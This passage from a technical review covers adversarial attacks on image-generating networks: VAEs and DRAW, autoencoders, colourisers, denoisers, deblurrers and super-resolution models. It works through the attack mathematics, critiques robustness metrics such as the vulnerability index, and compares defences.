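For the two ordinary VAEs, attacking the code worked about as well as attacking the output, except on MNIST, where the code attack was clearly stronger. These results suggest that the 2016 experiment, which scored only code attacks, did not greatly overstate the robustness of ordinary VAEs.

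The 16-step DRAW with attention averaged 95 when the attacker targeted its code and 47 when the target was its output. For the 16-step version without attention, the average fell from 75 to 26. Of the six networks, this version was the second most resistant to the code attack, but it tied with a plain VAE as the least resistant to the output attack.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence, meaning the repeated steps, and attention made DRAW more resistant. The evidence for attention is stronger, because it raised the average score under both attacks. Recurrence without attention raised the score from 19 to 75 against the code attack, but left it at 26 or 27 against the output attack. With attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score against the output attack by 10 points on average, although most of that gain came from MNIST. The effect of recurrence is also hard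 to isolate on CelebA, because the one-step networks had 2,500 recurrent units and the 16-step networks had 400.

The ranking of datasets also depends on the attack. Across all networks, CelebA scored 49 and MNIST 47 under the code attack, a difference within the margin of error. Under the output attack, CelebA scored 31 and MNIST 46. The paper calls CelebA the hardest dataset to attack, but it scored higher than MNIST only under the code attack.

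### Why sixteen codes are hard to match

Several features of DRAW may explain the gap, though the 2018 experiment didn't test them. An attacker has to match one code in an ordinary VAE but sixteen in the 16-step DRAW. Each code also depends on the random draws before it and on what is already on the canvas. The codes that the network produces for the same photograph of a face therefore differ from pass to pass, so the attacker has no fixed set of codes to match.

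The attacker also doesn't need to match the codes. The finished canvas is a sum of sixteen contributions, and many different sets of contributions can have the same sum. The output attack can use any set that adds up to the target picture, whereas the code attack tries to match the one sequence that the target itself would have produced.

Having many codes doesn't by itself prevent such an attack from working. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) attacked VAEs that stack several layers of codes, and found that matching all the layers at once worked better than matching only the top or bottom one. DRAW's high score may therefore be partly due to failed optimisation, for instance because gradients vanish on the way back to the input.

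The score of 95 itself suggests that the search failed. The 51 weights included C = 0, at which distortion was not penalised, so the attacker could simply replace the original with the target and match its code apart from random variation. At smaller distortions, the attacker could fade the original partway into the target. Such fades should score about 50 against a network that reconstructs faithfully, and the 16-step DRAW with attention reconstructs images well. The code attack therefore probably missed perturbations that anyone could make in an image editor. The output attack may also have missed them on MNIST, where it scored 69. However, a blend of two digits is an unusual input that DRAW might reconstruct badly, so scoring some plain fades would have been a useful check.

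### A score is only an upper limit

Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, trained the same kinds of network again while testing a defence, and found an even wider gap between the two attacks. On CelebA, the undefended 16-step DRAW with attention scored 93 against attacks on the code and 23 against attacks on the output. (Judging by the text, the table's headings for defended and undefended networks appear to be swapped, but the gap is similar in both columns.) A plain VAE scored 24 under the same output attack, so DRAW had lost its remaining advantage on faces. On MNIST it kept a small lead, 36 to 28.

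*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A defence may stop a gradient-based search without removing any of the damaging perturbations, and an attacker may find them again with a different loss function. This happened with DRAW when the loss compared output images instead of codes.

Averaging over attacks therefore gives a misleading score. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues give the 16-step DRAW with attention an overall average of 71, but an attacker who can try both attacks will use the one that works. Taking the lower of the two averages for each network gives 25 for the VAE, 27 for the convolutional VAE, 19 for the one-step DRAW without attention and 33 with it, and 26 for the 16-step DRAW without attention and 47 with it. The 16-step DRAW with attention still scores highest, but its lead over the one-step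 version with attention shrinks from 36 points to 14. Testing a third attack could only lower these numbers or leave them unchanged. For their visual comparison, the researchers chose the more successful attack on each network. No attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

Attacking the code is sometimes the better choice. *ARAE* (2020), a study of autoencoders that detect unusual images, describes the attack on the latent layer as the stronger one for its training method. The decoder can suppress a shift in the code, so a network's reconstructions may stay steady even when its codes are easy to change. This matters when another program uses the code directly, as Kos and colleagues' classifier did.

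The same problem has reappeared in much larger systems. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) attacks Cosmos 3, a model that predicts how a scene will change as a robot acts. Attacking the encoder's output alone barely altered the predictions. To have much effect, the attacker had to compute gradients through the sampler, which generates the prediction, though a single sampler step gave most of the effect. Attacks on the original encoder often succeeded as measured by distance in the latent space, but seldom as measured by the predicted position of the robot's hand.

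## The 2018 comparison of autoencoders with a colourisation network

The first attacks on autoencoders left it unclear whether these networks resist attack because they output images or because they reproduce their input. Balda and colleagues attacked two autoencoders and a colourisation network, which also outputs an image but must add colours that the input lacks. They found the colourisation network highly sensitive to small perturbations, and concluded that autoencoders are "somehow robust to adversarial noise" but that networks for other regression tasks may not be.

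The paper also works out which small perturbation does the most damage to a regression network. This analysis suggests why autoencoders and colourisers might differ. The experiment alone can't establish the reason, because the three networks differed in much more than their task.

### Replacing the network with a matrix

An exact search for the perturbation η that maximises the squared error ‖y − f(x + η)‖² is out of reach for a deep network, so Balda and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function near the clean image x:

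f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output value and one column per input value. Each entry is the rate at which one output value changes with one input value. An MNIST autoencoder has 784 input values and 784 output values, so its Jacobian has 614,656 entries. Every image has its own Jacobian. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows.

Putting the approximation into the squared error gives a constant plus two terms that depend on η:

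2 (f(x) − y)ᵀ Jη + ‖Jη‖²

The first term is large when the perturbation pushes the output further in the direction of its existing error. The second is large when the output changes a lot in any direction. Since a colouriser's true colours are unknown, Balda and colleagues take its clean output as correct. With y ≈ f(x), the first term vanishes and the problem becomes:

maximise ‖Jη‖ subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

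Under this assumption, a change to the output counts as damage even if it makes the colours more accurate. *Deep Koalarization* (Baldassarre, González Morín and Rodés-Guirao, 2017) introduced the design of the colouriser used in the experiment. In one of the paper's own tests, without any attack, the network turned rowers' green and yellow clothes red and blue. A perturbation that restored the true colours would count as a successful attack on that image.

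### The worst perturbation under three budgets

For an L2 budget, the problem has an exact solution. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions along which it stretches or shrinks inputs by factors called singular values. The attacker uses the whole budget in the direction with the largest singular value. For example, if a network with two inputs has singular values of 10 and 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the output by 1 if it points in the first direction and by 0.01 if it points in the second.

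Random noise has some component in every direction, so its typical effect depends on the root mean square of all the singular values. In the two-input example this is about 7.1, and noise does nearly as much damage as the attack. An image has many more directions. If a network with 784 inputs had one singular value of 10 and 783 of 0.1, the root mean square would be 0.37, and the attack would move the output 27 times as far as noise of the same length. The attack's advantage over noise depends on how unequal the singular values are, so it can be large even in a network that shrinks every perturbation.

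A budget can also limit the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. The most effective attack then changes a single value. Column k of the Jacobian lists the effect of input value k on every output value, so the attacker picks the longest column and changes the corresponding input by ε. On a grey image this is a single-pixel attack. A pixel in a colour image has three values, so the attacker also has to decide which of them to raise and which to lower.

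The worst perturbation is harder to find under an L∞ budget. It moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, because ‖Jη‖ is convex and so reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. For an MNIST digit, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, such patterns to choose from.

The best direction to move each pixel also depends on the directions chosen for the others. The attacker should move two pixels in the same direction if they affect the output in similar ways, and in opposite directions if their effects oppose each other. When three pixels all oppose one another, two of them must still move in the same direction, so their effects partly cancel out. Balda and colleagues relate the problem of choosing these directions to MaxCut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Both problems are NP-hard, which means no known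 method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

A technique called semidefinite programming gives approximate answers, but its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs multiplies the time by 64. Balda and colleagues use a faster greedy method:

1. Sort the pixels by the length of their columns in the Jacobian, longest first.
2. Move the first pixel up by ε.
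3. For each remaining pixel, choose the direction whose effect on the output agrees better with the combined effect of the pixels already chosen.

They point out that this may miss the best pattern. But in the linear approximation it can't do worse than random signs on average, because no pixel's change reduces the total built up so far.

### What a random offset contributes

All these solutions require the Jacobian. An autoencoder for colour images of 680 by 480 pixels has almost a million inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has nearly 10¹² entries, which is usually too many to store. Balda and colleagues therefore also derive an attack that linearises the loss instead of the network. At the clean image, the gradient of the loss is

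−2Jᵀ (y − f(x))

and backpropagation can compute it without storing J. With y = f(x) the bracket is zero, hence the random displacement at the start of the attack. At a displaced image x + r, the output differs from the clean output by about Jr, and the gradient is about

2JᵀJr

The gradient contains J twice, so it multiplies each component of r by the square of a singular value. A component with a singular value of 10 grows a hundredfold, and one with a singular value of 0.1 shrinks to a hundredth. Even a random offset therefore yields a gradient that points more towards the damaging directions than the offset itself, and the effect strengthens each time the attacker repeats the calculation from the new position. This is nearly the same procedure as power iteration, which numerical analysts use to find the largest singular value of a matrix.

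The iterative attack takes T steps of size ε/T, which can't add up to more than ε, so it doesn't have to project the perturbation back into the budget as PGD does. The offset only helps to compute the gradient, whereas PGD's random start becomes part of the perturbation. Balda and colleagues don't iterate the solutions that use the full Jacobian, because after one step the output no longer matches the reference and the term they had dropped can no longer be ignored.

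### Why an ideal linear autoencoder can't amplify a perturbation

Balda and colleagues don't explain why a colouriser should be easier to disturb than an autoencoder. Their analysis suggests an explanation, but it is an argument about an idealised network, and they report no singular values for the networks they attacked.

Consider an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear, with a code of k numbers. Its possible outputs form a flat k-dimensional space within the space of all images. If training minimises the squared error, the network outputs the point in that flat space closest to the input. (Strictly, this holds after subtracting the average training image.) An operation of this kind is a projection. Of its singular values, k equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so for every perturbation

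‖Jη‖ ≤ ‖η‖

The output never moves further than the input does. Assuming that the clean output is correct does not affect the result here. The reconstruction error of a projection is perpendicular to every possible change in the network's output, so the term that Balda and colleagues dropped was already zero.

An attack can still do much more damage than random noise of the same size. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, and the projection removes whatever lies outside the flat space. With 784 pixels and a code of 31 numbers, only 4% of the squared noise remains, a reduction of 14 dB. The projection does not reduce a perturbation that lies entirely inside the flat space, so such an attack is 14 dB more damaging than the noise, although the network amplifies neither. If the code is half the size of the input, the gap is only 3 dB.

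An autoencoder's training targets are its inputs, so if two training images differ slightly, their targets differ by exactly the same small amount. This limit doesn't apply to a colouriser, because its targets are colours, and two patches with almost the same pattern of light and dark may be red in one photograph and green in another. The network makes fewer errors if it responds strongly to whatever small difference separates them. Baldassarre and colleagues trained their colouriser on squared error and found that it often produced a greyish colour where several colours were possible, which should weaken its response in those cases. Its last layer also keeps the colour values within a fixed range, which limits the total damage but sets no minimum size for the perturbation that can cause it.

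Real autoencoders differ from the ideal because they are non-linear, so their Jacobian varies from image to image and can have singular values above 1. Training also penalises errors only on the training images, which do not vary in every direction. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every image. If black enters the network as 0, training on the reconstruction error never adjusts the first-layer weights attached to those pixels. An attacker who brightens a corner then sends a signal through weights that still have their random starting values.

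The earlier results on variational autoencoders suggest that real autoencoders amplify distortion. In the test by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, the plain VAE scored 27 on MNIST when they attacked its code, while a perfect copier would score 50. If the VAE's curve was close to a straight line, it amplified the distortion by a factor of nearly two. This is far less than the hundredfold differences in the numerical examples above, but more than a projection could produce.

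### How the three networks responded

Balda and colleagues trained a different network on each of three datasets and averaged the results over 20 randomly selected images per dataset. The autoencoders' compression rates imply that they encoded each MNIST image as about 31 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image as 1,536.

| Network | Images | Architecture | Budgets in the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 96% compression | MNIST, 28 by 28, grey | Fully connected | L2 and L∞ |
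| Autoencoder, 50% compression | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | Fully connected | Number of pixels changed |
| Colouriser | STL-10, 96 by 96, colour photographs turned grey | Convolutional, with a classifier attached | L∞ |

The 2018 study measured damage by the PSNR of the output and compared every attack with random noise under the same kind of budget. For the pixel attacks, the noise altered as many pixels as the attack did, but chosen at random.

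The MNIST autoencoder removed random noise from an example digit but failed to remove the adversarial perturbation, as a projection would. Taking several gradient steps worked better than taking one. The single-step solutions based on the full Jacobian were competitive with the iterative attacks, which suggests that the linear approximation was reasonably good for this network.

Changing one pixel had little effect on the CIFAR-10 autoencoder. An attack on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, did considerably more damage than changing 100 pixels at random. The size of that difference is uncertain because a doctoral thesis by the 2018 paper's first author, *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Balda Cañizares, 2019), reprints the graph with a legend that lists attacks on 1 and 10 pixels but none on 100.

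The colouriser's output changed markedly even when the attacked grey image looked nearly identical to the original. Iterating the attack lowered the output's PSNR by more than 10 dB compared with a single step, so the mean squared error grew more than tenfold.

Those 10 dB measure how much better the iterative attack was than the one-step attack, so they don't directly show how fragile the colouriser is. A gain of that size is possible even on a linear network. Suppose a network with 9,216 inputs, one for each pixel of an STL-10 image, had one singular value of 5 and all the others equal to 1. Under an L2 budget of ε, a single step from a typical random offset changes the output by about 1.6ε, because most of the step lies in the other 9,215 directions. Repeated steps bring the change close to 5ε, which is 10 dB more. Against a projection, a single step is already optimal, since every direction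 the projection keeps has the same singular value.

The attack on the colouriser used an L∞ budget, so this example is only a rough guide. But it is consistent with iterating having helped more on the colouriser than on the MNIST autoencoder. If it applies, the colouriser is much more sensitive to changes in a few directions than in the rest.

### Digits, photographs and the ceiling on PSNR

The experiment shows that small perturbations can disrupt a colouriser. It provides much weaker evidence about whether colourisation itself is the cause, because each network used a different dataset, and the only other network given an L∞ test was trained on handwritten digits.

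Balda and colleagues' own results suggest that the choice of images matters. DeepFool needed L∞ budgets of 0.076 and 0.164 against their two MNIST classifiers, but only 0.018 and 0.010 against two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The budgets for photographs were between 4 and 16 times smaller for the same task, although differences in architecture may explain part of this. A gap between an autoencoder for digits and a colouriser for photographs could therefore arise even if colour played no part. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder would have been a closer comparison, but its graph covers only pixel attacks.

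PSNR may also have hidden damage to the autoencoder. In the graphs that Balda Cañizares reprints, the MNIST autoencoder's output PSNR seems to level off near 22 dB, even when the perturbation is so faint that the input's PSNR is 40 dB. The colouriser's axis extends to about 40 dB. The difference probably arises because the autoencoder's output was compared with the original digit, so its own blur counted as error, while the colouriser's output was compared with its colouring of the unperturbed image, so only changes caused by the perturbation counted.

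The same added error would therefore appear as a much larger drop in decibels on the colouriser's graph than on the autoencoder's. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, 22 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.0063, and 40 dB to 0.0001. If an attack adds 0.001 to both errors, the colouriser falls from 40 dB to 29.6 dB, and the autoencoder only from 22 dB to 21.4 dB.

PSNR is also an odd measure for a colouriser, because swapping one plausible colour for another can lower it a lot. Baldassarre and colleagues dealt with this problem in their own evaluation by asking 41 people whether pictures were real or fake. On average, 46% took the recoloured pictures for real, though the researchers had hand-picked nine good ones. Balda and colleagues didn't run such a test on attacked images, so their results show that the colours changed but not that the pictures became implausible.

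The comparison with classifiers is no better supported. The two autoencoder experiments showed that chosen perturbations did more harm than noise, which is a sign of vulnerability. Balda and colleagues nevertheless regard these experiments as agreeing with the 2016 finding that autoencoders are more robust than classifiers.

The projection argument gives better support for the 2016 finding. At the perturbation budget that defeated the fully connected MNIST classifier, an autoencoder that did not amplify the perturbation would change its output by an average of at most about 0.076 per pixel, or a thirteenth of the brightness range, and the digit would still be easy to read. In the thesis, Balda Cañizares says autoencoders are generally more robust but also describes regression problems as "equally vulnerable". Fooling ratios and PSNRs cannot show which view is right because they have no common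 scale.

### The classifier inside the colouriser

The colouriser also had a component that neither autoencoder had. Baldassarre and colleagues reasoned that a network would choose better colours if it knew what a picture showed, for example an indoor scene or a view under water. They therefore attached a finished classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, to their network, which works as follows:

1. The network takes in the brightness channel of the image, in a colour space called L\*a\*b\*.
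2. An encoder with eight convolutional layers turns the brightness into a grid one eighth as wide and one eighth as high as the image, with 256 numbers at each position.
3. Inception-ResNet-v2 receives a resized copy of the same grey image and outputs 1,001 class scores, taken before the softmax.
4. The network attaches all 1,001 scores to every position of the grid, which makes 1,257 numbers per position.
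5. Another layer condenses these to 256, and a decoder turns the result into the two colour channels at full size.

About 80% of the numbers at each grid position therefore come from the classifier. They may have less than 80% of the influence, because the next layer may give them small weights. But attackers can change a classifier's scores with very small perturbations, and the same scores are used at every grid position, so one changed score could shift the colours across the whole picture. The colouriser receives the raw scores, so even a change too small to alter the top class reaches the decoder.

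Balda and colleagues trained this architecture on STL-10. If they kept the pretrained classifier, as the design prescribes, some of the weakness they found may come from the classifier rather than colourisation. They attacked the whole network, so their results don't show how much comes from each. An attack that held the classifier's 1,001 scores at their clean values would show how much damage remains without its contribution.

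The thesis has the same difficulty with another regression task, object detection. Balda Cañizares added a test of the detector YOLO and found that adversarial perturbations severely degraded its performance too. YOLO's convolutional layers were also trained to classify ImageNet photographs before they were trained to detect objects. The colourisation network and YOLO, which both performed badly under attack, therefore relied on layers trained for classification, while the two autoencoders that seemed robust were trained only to reproduce images.

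## One attack on sixteen networks that turn images into images

Balda and colleagues compared three networks that differed in task, architecture and training images. In *Deep Image Destruction* (2021, revised 2022), Jun-Ho Choi and colleagues attacked sixteen networks that perform five tasks. The attacks badly damaged the output of most of them, but the denoisers, which remove random noise from photographs, resisted well. Their explanation is that a denoiser removes what doesn't belong in a picture, whereas the other networks have to infer content missing from the input and amplify the perturbation in the process.

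### The networks and the attacks

| Task | Networks | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Colourisation | CIC | 1,000 photographs from ImageNet |
| Deblurring | DeepDeblur | The Köhler set of blurred photographs |
| Denoising | Three versions of DnCNN | 68 photographs from BSD500 |
| Super-resolution | EDSR, RCAN, CARN, SRResNet, SRGAN | 100 photographs (BSD100) |
| Translation | Six CycleGAN networks | Apples and oranges, horses and zebras, Van Gogh paintings and photographs |

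A super-resolution network enlarges a small image and fills in detail. A translation network redraws one kind of picture as another, such as a horse as a zebra. Each direction of translation counts as a separate network in the total of sixteen.

The main attack was iterative FGSM, which splits the single step of the fast gradient sign method into many small ones. At each step the attacker moves every pixel by ε/T in the direction that increases

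‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

where x′ is the attacked image, x the clean one and T the number of steps. The researchers used 50 steps and values of ε from 1 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 8 as the main setting. The procedure starts at the clean image, so the code presumably adds a small displacement like the one Balda and colleagues needed.

With ε = 8, each step is only 0.16 levels, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 50 steps push it the same way. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, uses the same attack and reports an input PSNR of 41.37 dB for EDSR with a limit of 8. That corresponds to a typical change of about 2.2 levels per pixel, which suggests that most pixels never reached the limit. An attack with larger steps could probably have done more harm.

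The other attack, FDA (feature disruptive attack), targets the values inside the network rather than its output. It raises values below the average and lowers those above it, which weakens the distinctions between features.

### The vulnerability index

To compare tasks, the researchers divided the PSNR of the attacked input by the PSNR of the attacked output. They called the result the vulnerability index:

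VI = PSNR(input) / PSNR(output)

An index of 1 means that the attacked input and output differ equally from their clean versions. Higher values mean that the attack damages the output more than the input.

Dividing decibels is odd because they are already logarithms. A network that turns a 30 dB input into a 15 dB output has an index of 2, and so does one that turns 40 dB into 20 dB, but the mean squared error grows about 32-fold in the first and 100-fold in the second.

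The index also changes with the budget even when the network's sensitivity stays the same. Suppose a network always multiplies the squared error by 32, which lowers the PSNR by 15 dB. Its index is 40/25 = 1.6 for a faint perturbation, 30/15 = 2 for a stronger one and 20/5 = 4 for a very strong one. Real networks behave much like this. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the squared error in most imaging tasks is roughly proportional to the squared size of the perturbation. Subtracting one PSNR from the other would have measured the amplification directly.

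By the ordinary index, which uses PSNR, the translation networks looked more vulnerable than the super-resolution networks. The order reversed when the researchers replaced PSNR with SSIM, a similarity score that compares local patterns. Attacks on translation networks changed textures a lot without making the picture look spoiled, while attacks on super-resolution networks left something closer to visible noise.

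### Removing content and inferring it

Random noise gives an index of about 1, and the denoisers stayed near that value even under attack. The colourisation, deblurring, super-resolution and translation networks did much worse. In the 2019 figures for EDSR, the attack gave a PSNR of 41.37 dB at the input and 17.05 dB at the output, an index of 2.4. A change of about 2 levels per pixel in the input became a change of about 36 levels in the output, 16 times as large.

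In the 2019 paper, bicubic interpolation also serves as a control for the researchers' explanation. It enlarges pictures, as EDSR does, but it blends neighbouring pixels with a fixed formula instead of inferring detail. It was the only method whose output was not much more damaged than its input.

Comparing the sixteen networks can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of architecture and training images, which also varied, and colourisation and deblurring had only one network each. Krainovic and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training the same small U-net, a common design for image restoration, to remove noise from ImageNet photographs and, separately, to undo a known blur. They used a larger U-net to reconstruct MRI scans from about a quarter of the usual measurements. The denoiser was more robust than the other two networks. To illustrate the damage, they used a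 perturbation with 3% of the input's energy for denoising but only 0.1% for deblurring.

They also worked out the best linear denoiser for images that lie in a flat space of few dimensions. It projects the noisy image onto that space, like the ideal linear autoencoder described earlier, and then multiplies the result by

s / (s + ν)

where s is the energy of the image and ν the energy of the noise that falls within the space. This factor is never above 1, so the ideal denoiser can't amplify a perturbation. The closest relative of an autoencoder among the five tasks is therefore also the most robust.

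Deblurring is different because a blur weakens some patterns more than others, and the network has to strengthen them again. If a fraction λ of a pattern survives the blur, the best linear network multiplies what is left by

sλ / (sλ² + ν)

With s = 1 and ν = 0.001, a pattern that the blur leaves intact is multiplied by almost exactly 1. A pattern that the blur has cut to a tenth is multiplied by 9.1, and so is any perturbation with the same pattern. The Jacobian's singular values measure this amplification.

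Missing detail also gives an attacker some control over what the network fills in. With a limit of 16 levels, Choi and colleagues made a super-resolution network change the number 87 in a photograph to 89, and all 20 people they asked read it as 89. In another test, they used a video frame with half-closed eyes as the target for a frame with open eyes, and 10 of the 20 people saw closed eyes. These targets differed little from the originals, unlike those in the 2016 attack on autoencoders, which tried to replace one digit with another. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (2022) found that deblurring networks that are given the blur were relatively stable against extreme changes of content but still vulnerable to localised ones.

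### A colouriser trained as a classifier

The colouriser in the 2018 experiment had a trained classifier attached, which might have caused some of its vulnerability. CIC was also vulnerable without an attached classifier, but its training was itself a form of classification.

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) introduced CIC in *Colorful Image Colorization*. They divided the range of possible colours into 313 bins and trained the network to predict a probability for each bin at every pixel. They used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with extra weight on rare colours. They avoided squared error because it tends to produce greyish colours.

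The network sharpens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. It then averages the bins' colours, weighted by these probabilities, to get one colour per pixel. Zhang and colleagues chose T = 0.38 as a compromise, because the plain average (T = 1) looked faded and always picking the most likely bin (T near 0) left blotches.

CIC therefore outputs continuous colour values, as a regression network does, but it was trained as a classifier. The last step may also make it easier to attack. Suppose the network gives red a probability of 0.55 and blue 0.45, and a perturbation swaps the two. With a plain average, the swap would shift 10 percentage points of weight from red to blue. With sharpening, it shifts 26 points, as red's share falls from 0.63 to 0.37. Near a tie, sharpening multiplies the effect by 1/T, or about 2.6.

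Training on colour bins can't fully explain why colourisers are vulnerable, since the network Balda and colleagues attacked followed a design trained on squared error. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of CIC on squared error. Attacking both versions would show how much the bins contribute.

### Sharper textures and fine detail

*Deep Image Destruction* lists the training method and the training images among the factors that affect the damage. The clearest numbers on training method come from the 2019 paper, which compared two super-resolution networks with the same architecture, RRDB and ESRGAN. ESRGAN was trained with a second network that learns to tell its output from real photographs, a setup called a generative adversarial network (GAN). Under attack, RRDB's output had a PSNR of 14.59 dB and ESRGAN's had 9.57 dB, so ESRGAN's squared error was about three times as large. Choi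 and colleagues suggest that GAN training teaches a network to produce sharp textures, which it then builds out of the perturbation.

The effect of the training images is harder to separate from other differences between the networks. Among the super-resolution networks in the 2021 study, EDSR, RCAN and CARN were trained on one collection of photographs, and SRResNet and SRGAN on another, but their architectures also differed. The CycleGAN networks shared an architecture, but each pair produced different kinds of images.

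The researchers also restricted the perturbation to one band of spatial frequencies. High frequencies carry fine detail such as hair and fabric, and low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness. Super-resolution networks were vulnerable at high frequencies, which they use to detect texture. Low-frequency patterns passed through with little change, so an attacker limited to them had to make the perturbation so large that it visibly damaged the input as well as the output.

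### Attacks designed for denoisers

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, objected that earlier studies had merely borrowed their attacks from classification. Adding the same value to every pixel, for example, raises the measured error but only brightens the picture. Their own attack starts from a noisy photograph and repeats these steps:

1. Change the pixels in the direction that increases the squared error between the denoiser's output and the original clean photograph.
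2. Subtract the average change, so that the overall brightness stays the same.
3. If the perturbation exceeds the L2 budget, shrink it to fit, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

To keep the comparison fair, the attacked images had less random noise, which made room for the perturbation. In one test, the ordinary images had random noise of 15 levels, while the attacked ones had random noise of 8 levels and a perturbation of up to 7. The quality of DnCNN's output fell from 32.78 dB to 26.25 dB after five steps.

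The denoiser may still have improved the picture, depending on how the perturbation relates to the noise. If the two point in the same direction, they add up to 15 levels and the input has a PSNR of 24.6 dB, slightly worse than the output. If they are unrelated, they combine to 10.6 levels and the input, at 27.6 dB, is better than the output.

Even so, the amplification is modest. The output's error rose from about 5.9 to 12.4 brightness levels, so a perturbation of 7 levels must have moved the output by roughly 6.5 to 18 levels. That is a factor between 0.9 and 2.6, compared with 16 for EDSR.

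Some denoisers are more fragile than others. In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the ordinary DnCNN lost 0.8 dB on average under an attack with an L∞ budget of about 3 levels, while DnCNN-B, a version built for an unknown amount of noise, lost 4.0 dB. By the same calculation as before, DnCNN-B amplified the perturbation by a factor of at least 1.6. At this budget, a factor of 1.6 gives a vulnerability index of only about 1.1, so an index near 1 doesn't rule out some amplification.

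Newer deblurring networks show that the gap between tasks remains wide. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, attacked Restormer, a leading restoration network, with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of about 8 levels. Its PSNR fell from 31.99 dB to 7.58 dB, which implies an amplification of at least 12. NAFNet, a simplified relative, dropped to 5.95 dB, which is worse than a plain mid-grey rectangle, since that would score at least 6.0 dB on any photograph.

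The later attacks therefore weaken the claim that denoisers are safe, but they leave the contrast between removing and inferring largely intact.

### Perturbations that work on other networks

An attacker can also compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that damages many different images. The researchers found that a pattern computed for one kind of image network can also harm a network that does a different task. In the 2019 results, perturbations tailored to one image transferred unevenly. Those made for EDSR lowered ESRGAN's output to 16.26 dB, about as low as EDSR's own 16.14 dB, but left the small network CARN-M at 37.74 dB, a difference that few people would see.

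Denoisers have unusually similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2024), perturbations made for DnCNN reduced SwinIR's performance by 1.0 dB on average, although SwinIR is a transformer with a very different architecture. According to the same paper, perturbations made for ResNet classifiers do much less harm to VGG classifiers. Perturbations also transferred between two copies of DnCNN, one trained on animals and the other on landscapes.

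Ning and colleagues argue that the denoisers are alike because they were all trained on the same artificial noise. In an image with many pixels, the overall strength of random noise hardly varies from sample to sample. With 65,536 pixels and a noise level of 25, nearly every sample has a strength within about 0.2 of 25. A small perturbation can move the noise outside this range, and none of the denoisers were trained on noise like that.

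The strength of the attacked noise alone can't explain the failures, though. In the 2023 paper, the same group raised ordinary random noise to the same strength, and the denoisers removed it normally. Perturbations also don't always transfer between networks that do the same task. Those made for DnCNN-B lowered another blind denoiser's performance by 2.6 dB but barely affected networks trained for a known noise level.

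Choi and colleagues describe earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who attacked a super-resolution network to mislead the programs that used its output, including an image classifier. Later papers on attacking super-resolution networks include *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) and *RefSR-Adv* (2026).

### What it costs to clean the input

*Deep Image Destruction* also tested five defences. Three come from work on classifiers and alter the input to try to destroy the perturbation: JPEG compression, random resizing, and reducing the number of brightness levels. Adversarial training, also common for classifiers, includes attacked images in the training set. Super-resolution researchers introduced the fifth, geometric self-ensemble, to improve output quality. It runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the image, reverses the flips and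 rotations in the outputs, and averages them.

JPEG compression lowered the vulnerability index most, though not to 1. It also degraded the output most when there was no attack. Self-ensemble best preserved quality without an attack, followed by adversarial training. With EDSR, none of the defences removed the visible damage.

A classifier can tolerate losing some detail because a small shift in its scores usually leaves the label unchanged, but for a network that outputs an image, any missing detail counts as error. JPEG compression is especially harmful to super-resolution because it discards the faint textures from which the network infers detail.

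Simple defences can still recover a good deal of the lost image quality. In 2019, Choi and colleagues shrank the attacked image by one pixel and resized it back before giving it to EDSR, which raised the output from 16.14 dB to 25.01 dB. Self-ensemble raised it to 23.47 dB. These figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker who knows about either defence could include it when computing the gradient.

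Adversarial training also makes networks perform worse on unattacked images. Agnihotri and colleagues found that it raised Restormer's score under the 20-step attack from 7.58 dB to 21.58 dB, but lowered its score on unattacked images from 31.99 dB to 30.25 dB. For denoisers, Yan and colleagues gained 1.26 dB under attack and lost 0.32 dB on ordinary noise. Unexpectedly, their training also raised the denoiser's score on real noise from smartphone cameras, which was not in its training data, from 27.20 dB to 33.44 dB.

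For the ideal linear denoiser, Krainovic and colleagues calculated the price exactly. A denoiser that is optimal against perturbations of size ε has an error on unattacked images of

sν / (s + ν − ε²)

With s = 1 and ν = 0.1, the error is 0.091 if the designer ignores attacks and 0.125 if the perturbation may have 30% of the image's energy. The safer denoiser shrinks its output more, which limits the perturbation but also fades the picture. They proved that training this denoiser on inputs with the right amount of extra random noise gives the same result as adversarial training. With their U-nets, this method, which needs less computation, worked as well as adversarial training for denoising but less well for deblurring and MRI, and it tended to produce smoother images.

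## Perturbations that stop recent models from colouring an image

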